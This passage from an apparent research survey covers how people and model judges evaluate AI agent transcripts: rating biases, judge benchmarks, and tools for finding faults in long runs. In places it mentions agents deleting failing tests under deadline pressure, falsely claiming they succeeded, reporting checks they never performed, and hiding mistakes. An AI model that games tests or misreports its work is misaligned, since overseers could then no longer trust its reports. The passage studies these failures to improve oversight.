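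If people rate transcripts in this way, an agent that solves a hard problem and then spends twenty routine steps tidying its files might get a lower rating than one that stops at the solution and leaves the files for someone else to tidy.

Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2010), in *“End-of-life” biases in moral evaluations of others*, report four experiments in which people judged someone's character mostly by how the person behaved at the end of life, even after a much longer period of opposite behaviour. The effect appeared only when the person had changed on purpose and died soon afterwards, so timing alone doesn't explain why the ending counted for more. Newman and colleagues conclude that people take a deliberate change at the end of life to reveal the person's "true self".

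People may give more weight to a change for the worse than to a change for the better. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) describe research in which people revised their opinion of someone's character more when bad acts followed good ones than in the reverse order. By that pattern, run C's bad last step would lower its rating more than run B's recovery would raise its rating.

### Rating replies or whole conversations

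Researchers have also asked people to rate AI systems both turn by turn and overall. The studies described here date from 2019 to 2024 and involve short conversations or searches. Some used people playing the part of a system, and the others used systems far weaker than today's agents.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of finding out which of two chatbots is better. Each conversation had six messages from a person and six from the chatbot. In the first method, the person saw two possible replies at every turn, one from each chatbot, and chose the better one. In the second, a person read two finished conversations and chose between the chatbots. Two further methods used one chatbot at a time, with a rating for each reply and another at the end. (The fifth method, in which each chatbot talked to itself, is not in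 the table.)

The researchers expected BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, to do better. The table shows how often it came out ahead when people chose the chatbot they preferred or, in the methods with one chatbot, rated it for preference.

| How the other chatbot differed | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
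| Wrote shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Had one thirtieth as many parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Had no training on purpose-built conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method did best in every row. Side-by-side comparison showed the difference in length much more clearly than separate ratings, probably because people could see both lengths at once. This doesn't prove the longer replies were better, and a method that picks up people's preference for long text may mislead an evaluator who wants accurate answers. All the methods had difficulty detecting the difference in size, though judgements of the whole conversation did slightly better than judgements of single replies.

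The last row is the most relevant to transcripts. The chatbot without conversation training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. BlenderBot won 93% of the time when the people having the conversation judged it, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when people read finished conversations and said which chatbot sounded more human. Smith and colleagues suggest that an odd reply is obvious to the person who has just asked the question and less obvious to someone reading later, as a transcript reviewer does.

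Part of the gap comes from the aggregation rule. The 93% is a win rate over conversations, where BlenderBot wins a conversation if it wins more of the replies after the first. Counting each of those replies separately gives 82% for preference and 84% for sounding human. Both are still well above the figures from people who compared whole conversations.

Smith and colleagues also combined the two kinds of comparison, hoping to get the advantages of both. The combination did reasonably well in most cases but did not always beat the better single method. Overall ratings of one chatbot also varied more when the researchers repeated the comparison with different batches of ratings.

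### Which turns decide the overall rating

The same people rated each of BlenderBot's replies and the whole conversation, so Smith and colleagues could estimate how much each reply counted towards the final rating. Later replies generally counted for more. The researchers suggest that people may have remembered recent replies better. Another explanation is that the first replies are mostly greetings, which give a rater little to judge, so even someone with perfect memory would have good reason to give them less weight.

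*Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people ran several searches to complete a complex task. Their satisfaction with the whole session correlated most strongly with their satisfaction with the last search. Their satisfaction with any one search also depended on the other searches in the session. If people judge agents' steps in the same way, they could score a mediocre step higher after a series of bad steps than after good ones, so scoring steps separately wouldn't remove every effect of order.

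In Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 32 people rated 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than earlier turns did. In 10.8% of their written comments, raters mentioned success at the end, such as the system having "finally" recommended a good film. Raters still gave a satisfactory overall rating to 64% of the conversations they called inefficient.

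In these two studies, the ending is hard to separate from the outcome. A conversation about films succeeds when the person accepts a suggestion, which often happens in the last turn. Searches may work the same way if people stop when they find what they need. The studies could therefore be measuring an effect of success rather than of position.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite order effect. For 45 days, 51 people sent their own questions to a search assistant played by 25 other people, who looked up the answers. Afterwards, the users rated each answer and then the whole conversation. A weighted average of the ratings for single answers predicted the overall rating best when early answers had more weight.

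A plain average of the user's own turn ratings worked nearly as well as any weighting. The test was to pick which of two conversations the same user had found satisfactory. The plain average was right 86.6% of the time, and a weighted average 87.8%. Conversations were short, with about three answers each, so "early" usually meant the first answer. Perhaps that answer met the main need and the rest dealt with follow-up questions.

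Chu and colleagues also had outsiders rate some of the conversations. On a five-grade scale, the outsiders gave the same grade as the user for 39% of turns and 33% of whole conversations. The average of their turn ratings identified the more satisfactory of two conversations 66.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for their overall ratings. When the outsiders discussed their overall ratings and agreed on one, the figure rose to 69.0%, a larger gain than from using turn ratings.

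These studies don't justify a fixed correction for order, such as giving the last steps less weight on the assumption that reviewers overrate them. The direction of the effect seems to depend on when the important part of the task happens, and an agent may do its most important work at any point in a long run.

### An experiment with transcripts

To test these effects directly on transcript reviewers, researchers would have to change the order or the result while keeping the agent's conduct the same.

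To test for outcome bias, the shop could show reviewers run A and randomly give each one a note that the order was eligible, a note that the shop had already refunded it, or a note that didn't mention eligibility. All reviewers would see the same ten steps and rate only how well the agent had worked. Any difference in ratings between the first two groups would be an effect of the result. Comparing them with the third group would show whether good news raises the rating or bad news lowers it. The bypass experiments couldn't show this, because everyone in them knew the result.

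Testing the effect of order is harder because most steps make sense only after the ones before them. The experimenter could use a run in which the agent handles twelve unrelated requests, one of them badly, and vary the position of the badly handled request. Suppose that request scores 0.1 and the other eleven each score 0.9.

| Position of the bad request | Mean | Peak–end rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.83 | 0.5 |
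| Sixth | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Last | 0.83 | 0.1 |

The three versions should get the same rating if reviewers average, but the third should get a much lower one if they base their ratings on the peak and the end. Adding another twelve sound requests would show whether the number of good steps matters. Having some reviewers score every request before giving an overall rating would show whether that reduces the effect of order.

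The run would have to end with the same result in all versions. If the bad request came last and also left the run in a worse state, the experiment could not separate the effect of the request's position from the effect of the outcome. The film study has the same problem.

Such a test can be small if the effect is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 63 reviewers for each version. An effect of d = 0.2 would require about 390 for each. If each review takes an hour, comparing two versions would take about 126 hours of work in the first case and 780 in the second. The experimenter could run the same test on model judges with much less work, but the results wouldn't show how people behave.

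### When the ending deserves more weight

Late steps sometimes deserve more weight because an agent often tests its work near the end and writes its report there. If the agent discovers that an early assumption was wrong, saying so lets the user repair the damage, while hiding it may leave the user relying on the work for months. A reviewer who reads the last steps closely for this reason is looking for evidence about the whole run, which would matter just as much if the agent had tested and reported its work halfway through.

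Many agents also leave actions that they can't undo, such as sending a payment or publishing a file, until the end. Mistakes in these actions deserve more weight because they do more harm. Raters should judge a payment just as strictly if the agent sends it at step 2.

The true-self explanation is a poor reason to give an agent's ending more weight. A person who changes late in life may have learned something and would presumably carry it into any further years. A model's weights usually stay the same during a run, and the next run starts afresh. The agent's behaviour at step 4 therefore predicts how it will begin the next job at least as well as its behaviour at step 400 does. Late steps are better evidence of how it handles situations that arise late, such as running out of time or still having failing tests. An agent that follows the rules for hours and then deletes the failing tests just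 before a deadline has shown how it behaves under that pressure.

The outcome can be fair evidence about conduct when the reviewer knows less than the agent did. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful when the person judging lacks the decision-maker's information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. A transcript supplies much of that information, but only to someone who reads it, so a reviewer who has seen two per cent of a long run has more reason to consider the outcome than one who has read every step.

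Even then, a bad result can be more informative than a good one. Suppose that half of all agents are careful and mishandle 1% of refund requests, while the other half are careless and mishandle 10%. After one correctly handled request, the chance that the agent is careful rises only from 50% to about 52% (0.99 ÷ 1.89). After one mishandled request, the chance that it is careless rises from 50% to about 91% (0.10 ÷ 0.11). One mishandled request may therefore be a good reason to read the transcript.

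In run A, the correct result was luck, because the agent never learned whether the order was eligible. Once a reviewer has seen that the check is missing, the result adds no information about whether the agent followed the rules. If the shop had already refunded the kettle, it would have lost $48 and the outcome score would rightly have been 0, but the conduct rating should have been the same. To keep the result from influencing that rating, the shop only has to collect the rating before telling the reviewer whether the order was eligible, since the transcript doesn't reveal it.

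It can't hide the result of run C in the same way, because the wrong amount is both the bad result and the agent's own mistake. Marking down step 10 is fair, but some of the harm could still depend on luck. If the payment system had rejected any refund above the purchase price, the same mistake would have cost the shop nothing. A reviewer of conduct should give the mistake the same mark in both cases.

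If the payment tool's response in run C showed $84, the agent could have noticed the mistake before writing its closing message to the customer, so the ending contains a missed chance to correct the slip as well as the slip itself. The agent in run A could have said in its closing message that it hadn't checked eligibility, and the shop could then have checked the order itself. A reviewer would have good reason to rate run A higher for saying so, even though it would not change the refund.

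A reviewer who reads the two runs as they stand will probably prefer A, even though only A's agent broke a rule. A ends with a clean step and a correct refund, while C ends with a mistake and a loss. Outcome bias, extra weight on endings and the stronger reaction to bad acts that follow good ones would all favour A. Before treating this preference as a finding about conduct, the shop should check whether the reviewer still prefers A without knowing if A's customer was entitled to the money.

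## How accurate reviewers of whole transcripts are

Even a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can reach the wrong verdict. To measure how often this happens, *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) recorded people doing computer tasks and then paired some of the recordings with the wrong instruction.

### Good work on the wrong request

Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves following each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, even though the person worked competently throughout. In one 115-step failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the file, so the judge has to notice that one shape is wrong.

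The benchmark has 1,373 items, 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median of 121 steps. After setting some aside for development, Lù and colleagues had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) give eight verdicts each on every remaining item. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into a hard subset of 227 successes and 301 failures. The score for a judge is its balanced accuracy:

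balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) ÷ 2.

A judge that rejected everything would classify 57% of the hard subset correctly, because failures outnumber successes, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

Lù and colleagues tested eleven models as judges: Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash Lite, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, three open-weight Qwen models and two open-weight Gemma 4 models. None is more recent than April 2026, so later models may do better. Some judges received the whole record in one request, with a screenshot and an action for every step. Others could search the record with tools and chose which screenshots to open. The table shows results on the hard subset for four of the models.

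| Judge | Access to the record | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
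| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools did best, but given the number of items, its 95% interval is roughly 77% to 84%, so its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. It scored 92.6% on the easier subset.

Judges with the same balanced accuracy can give very different results. If an agent succeeds in half its runs, the error rates in the table imply a measured success rate of about 43% with Gemini reading everything at once, and 66% with Qwen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that judge models err in opposite directions, and it warns that misjudging even 10–15% of runs can change the ranking of agents substantially.

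Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by 7. An earlier Qwen model with tools helped to select the items, which may have put Qwen with tools at a disadvantage on the hard subset. The same selection should have helped it on the easier subset, but it did slightly worse with tools there too (93.6% against 96.0% without them). Qwen may have looked at too few screenshots. It opened six per run on average and GPT-5.5 opened twelve, out of a hundred or more in a typical recording. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the software around the judge (the harness) also changed, and Qwen scored 71.6% in one harness and 51.2% in another.

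The decisive evidence is often in the middle of a recording. Lù and colleagues found that Qwen's balanced accuracy was 49% when it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. When it saw full recordings without the instruction, it accepted about 99% of them, successes and failures alike. A run that looks competent and ends tidily is therefore weak evidence that the agent did what the user asked.

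Judges had most trouble identifying harmful side effects, such as posting a message to the wrong Slack channel. GPT-5.5 gave the correct failure type for only 24% of these runs, but it usually rejected the run even when it misclassified the failure. It wrongly accepted only 30 failures of any kind in the hard subset, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 runs there with side effects. A team could make some use of these rejections while treating the explanations with caution.

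### An earlier test with real agents

The failures in *AgentHorizon* are all near misses by people, with none of the loops, crashes and false claims that agents produce. The earlier *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by four web agents. GPT-4o had the highest precision (the share of accepted runs that really succeeded), at 69.8%, and it accepted 83.1% of the successful runs.

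Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it isn't comparable with balanced accuracy. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a later analysis of the same benchmark, reports that the GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. That puts its balanced accuracy between about 83% and 89%. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model but scored lower, at 80.9%, probably because *AgentHorizon*'s near misses were harder to spot than ordinary failures by 2025 web agents. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of failures it had to detect.

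Many of the GPT-4o judge's errors came from accepting the agent's claims as true. In one run, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. *AgentHorizon* can't test for this weakness because its recordings contain only screenshots and actions, not the agent's reasoning.

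### How reliable the human verdicts are

Both benchmarks treat human verdicts as correct, and those verdicts took a lot of work to reach. The company that made the recordings for *AgentHorizon* reported 6,077.5 hours of work on 850 recordings, with 3,400 hours for writing the instructions and doing the tasks and 2,677.5 hours for review. That is more than three hours of review per recording, although the average recording lasts less than 12 minutes.

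Even so, the reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings (38%) because they could not resolve concerns about whether the recording satisfied the instruction. Every recording was a possible success, since the person had set out to follow that instruction.

This isn't a measured error rate for reviewers, because some annotators may have made mistakes, some instructions may have been ambiguous, and some screenshots may not have shown enough. But the same problems arise with agents, and an evaluator can't leave out the unclear runs. If the 850 recordings were one agent's runs, its success rate could be anywhere from 62%, counting only the 523 confirmed successes, to 100%. The judges' scores also cover only the cases that reviewers could settle, so they don't show how judges would handle the others. An evaluator would do better to allow a verdict of "can't tell" and report the range of possible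 success rates.

Reviewers scrutinized the failures much less, spending about 15 minutes on each, and kept all 850. That result is plausible because the annotators wrote the two instructions to conflict, but reviewers were less likely to catch any mistakes among the failures.

Some of the errors counted against judges are disputable. One task specified which folder a software project should be copied into. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the run because the copy appeared to be in the program's default folder instead. The human label was "success", so this counted as Claude's error. If Claude was right about the location, though, a strict reviewer could reasonably also reject the run.

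*AgentHorizon* doesn't measure how often independent reviewers agree. For *AgentRewardBench*, a second expert labelled one agent's runs on one set of at most 100 tasks and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time. If both experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would mislabel about 5.7% of runs, and a perfect judge would match either expert only about 94% of the time. The annotators discussed disagreements until they had a clear label, but this wouldn't catch mistakes that both had made. Most runs had only one annotator.

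Human verdicts are still useful for detecting a judge that accepts a third of all failures, but less so for deciding whether a judge that agrees with them 94% of the time is worse than one that agrees 96% of the time. At that level of agreement, someone has to reread the disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors.

### Endings and length

Whole-run judges may also rely too much on the end of a transcript. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for research agents, whose transcripts can exceed four million characters. They report that a model asked for a free-form critique reliably focused on whatever stood out in the last few thousand tokens. They observed this while designing the judge, but they give no figure for the effect and did not test it by moving the same fault to different positions.

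People sometimes give extra weight to endings too, but this pattern may have a different cause. A model has the text in its input but may use it unevenly. The end of a research run also contains the agent's conclusions and its review of its own report, which deserve a close reading anyway.

There is also little evidence that judges prefer longer runs. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test in which a judge compares a run with the same run padded with repeated steps, but reports no results for agent runs. Its measurements cover only written answers and one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). A judge with a general preference for length would choose the padded answer more than half the time, so these look more like occasional mistakes.

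Researchers have better measurements of how accuracy changes with length. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that accuracy was fairly stable for runs under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that compared two runs lost the most accuracy, probably because they had to read both. Side-by-side comparison may therefore make judges less accurate on long runs, even if it helps with short ones. Judges also tended to reward an agent for trying again after an error, even if it only repeated the failed call. For a run like B, an evaluator would need to check that the judge had recognised an actual correction.

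Judges may be biased against long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench* without rerunning it. In that analysis, three judges accepted 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18–48% of the successful runs that were long or had reached the step limit. Length may not be the cause, because a successful run that stops at the limit may look unfinished. This effect also differs from duration neglect, which concerns people's ratings rather than the accuracy of verdicts.

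### Errors that depend on the agent

As with single steps, a judge that finds some kinds of run harder than others will treat some agents unfairly. *AgentRewardBench* provides a clear example. On tasks from WebArena, the experts and the GPT-4o judge gave these success rates:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 points |
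| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 points |

The judge overrated every agent, but it overrated Qwen enough to move it ahead of GPT-4o. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared agents on the same tasks to test whether such differences could be due to chance. Error rates varied with the agent for 9 of 15 evaluators, or for 5 after correcting for multiple tests. Judges showed little sign of treating GPT-4o's runs differently from those of other agents, so bias towards its own runs doesn't explain the GPT-4o judge's errors.

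Evaluators sometimes measure a judge's accuracy once and use it to correct every agent's score. If the judge accepts a share s of successes and rejects a share t of failures, the correction is

corrected success rate = (share of runs accepted + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1).

Suppose that s is 0.8 and t is 0.9 on average. One agent has long runs and succeeds in 60% of them, but the judge accepts only half of those successes. The judge accepts 34% of the agent's runs overall, and the corrected success rate is also 34%. Another agent has short runs and succeeds in 50% of them, and the judge accepts 90% of those successes. Its corrected rate is 57%, which is 23 points higher than the better agent's.

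Ameur and colleagues measured this problem in simulations with four agents. A single correction for all of them never recovered the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of every agent's runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

share of runs accepted by the judge + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample,

with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the judge accepts 60% of an agent's 1,000 runs, and the human verdicts in a random sample of 120 are on average 8 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 52%. The method doesn't require anyone to know why the judge errs. In the simulations, a more elaborate version kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points.

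The sample of human verdicts still has to be large enough. In this example, if the judge and the people disagree on 20% of runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. Using only the 120 human verdicts would give about 4.6 points, so this judge saves hardly any work. If they disagreed on 5% of runs, the standard error would be about 2 points. The method also assumes that the human verdicts are correct, and *AgentHorizon*'s 327 excluded recordings give reason to doubt that.

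### Making the judge look further

Fei and colleagues tried to stop their judge from concentrating on the end of the transcript by making it cover fixed stages: planning, retrieval, execution, analysis, writing and self-review, followed by problems that span several stages. A program rejects the judge's analysis if any section is too short or has too few findings, and requires evidence such as a line number or file name. The judge can open the agent's code and data, and rerun calculations that need little compute when a result looks suspicious.

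Three experts labelled 50 runs for 45 kinds of failure. The judge's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in one request. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.85, but only after five rounds of revising the categories, so experts new to the task would probably agree less.

The comparison can't show how much the fixed stages contributed, because the better judge also had more evidence. Access to the files matters in some cases. One agent reported a cross-check based on a catalogue of 44 passages, but its code contained no such catalogue. A grader that hadn't compared the report with the code gave it full marks.

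Requiring a minimum number of findings makes it hard for the judge to report that a run was mostly sound. The judge normally has to list at least 28 problems per run, and after a rejection it must list at least five more than before. About 15% of the failures it identified were absent from the experts' labels. The design seems better suited to diagnosing runs that went wrong than to deciding whether a run went wrong.

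Other judges check what the agent produced. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 516 runs involving web searches, files, databases and office documents. For searches, the judge looked up the facts online. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the end state, and the judge then opened the files or queried the database.

Accuracy here means F1, which combines precision with the share of true successes that the judge accepts. These tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing evidence. Longer reasoning helped less reliably. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort.

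Tools helped both models here but not Qwen in *AgentHorizon*, perhaps because the tools here provided new evidence. In *AgentHorizon*, they only gave the judge another way to read the same record. Tools also help only with what the judge can look up. A judge would find run C's wrong payment in the shop's database, but not run A's skipped check.

### Helping people find the right passages

For very long runs, software can direct human reviewers to the passages that matter. Pilditch and colleagues' program, Transect, shows a run as a timeline of the agent's activities, messages from people, sub-agents' work and token use. Each label on the timeline links to the part of the transcript it came from, so a reviewer can check it.

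Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on the research run of almost 13 million tokens. A model judge gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs one label for the type of research work. It labelled only two as forming hypotheses and none as designing an analysis. Writing and reviewing the paper used roughly three quarters of the tokens. The researchers suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the judge may have missed some because it could give each output only one label. A reviewer can start with the two labelled outputs and then look for any others the judge missed.

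The program also has displays that don't depend on a model's opinion. One shows which sub-agents opened files that others had written. Another checks references against public databases. It could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of 69 in the paper that human researchers had written on the same question. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily false, but a reviewer now knows which 18 to check.

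The case study shows that Transect makes passages easier to find, but Pilditch and colleagues did not test whether it makes reviewers' verdicts more accurate. Such a test would need transcripts with known faults and two groups of reviewers, one with Transect and one without, given equal time.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The judge in the Transect study labelled every output five times, and all five labels matched for 81.7% of outputs. This shows that its labels are fairly repeatable but not that they are correct, as Pilditch and colleagues stress, because a judge that gave every output the same label would score 100% on this measure. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had done the research. If the model is wrong about what forming a hypothesis involves, the same error could appear in both its research and all five rounds of labelling.

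Taking the majority of several verdicts can lower accuracy. If each of three independent verdicts on a certain kind of run has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 35% of the time, even though the extra verdicts make the evaluator more confident.

Different models can make the same mistakes about whole runs, as they can about single steps. The analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite found substantial dependence between judges' verdicts, even among runs of similar length with the same true outcome. Two of the judges used the same underlying model. When three judges all accept a run, they may have found the same good evidence or believed the same false claim by the agent, and their verdicts alone can't show which.

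Even the correct answers in a benchmark can come from agreement between models. For 27 of its runs, *AJ-Bench* took the majority verdict of six language models as the correct answer. One of the six, GPT-5, was also among the judges being tested. On those runs, a judge can score well by making the same mistakes as the other models. A database lookup, a repeated calculation or a fault planted by researchers provides a better test, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the models' verdicts.
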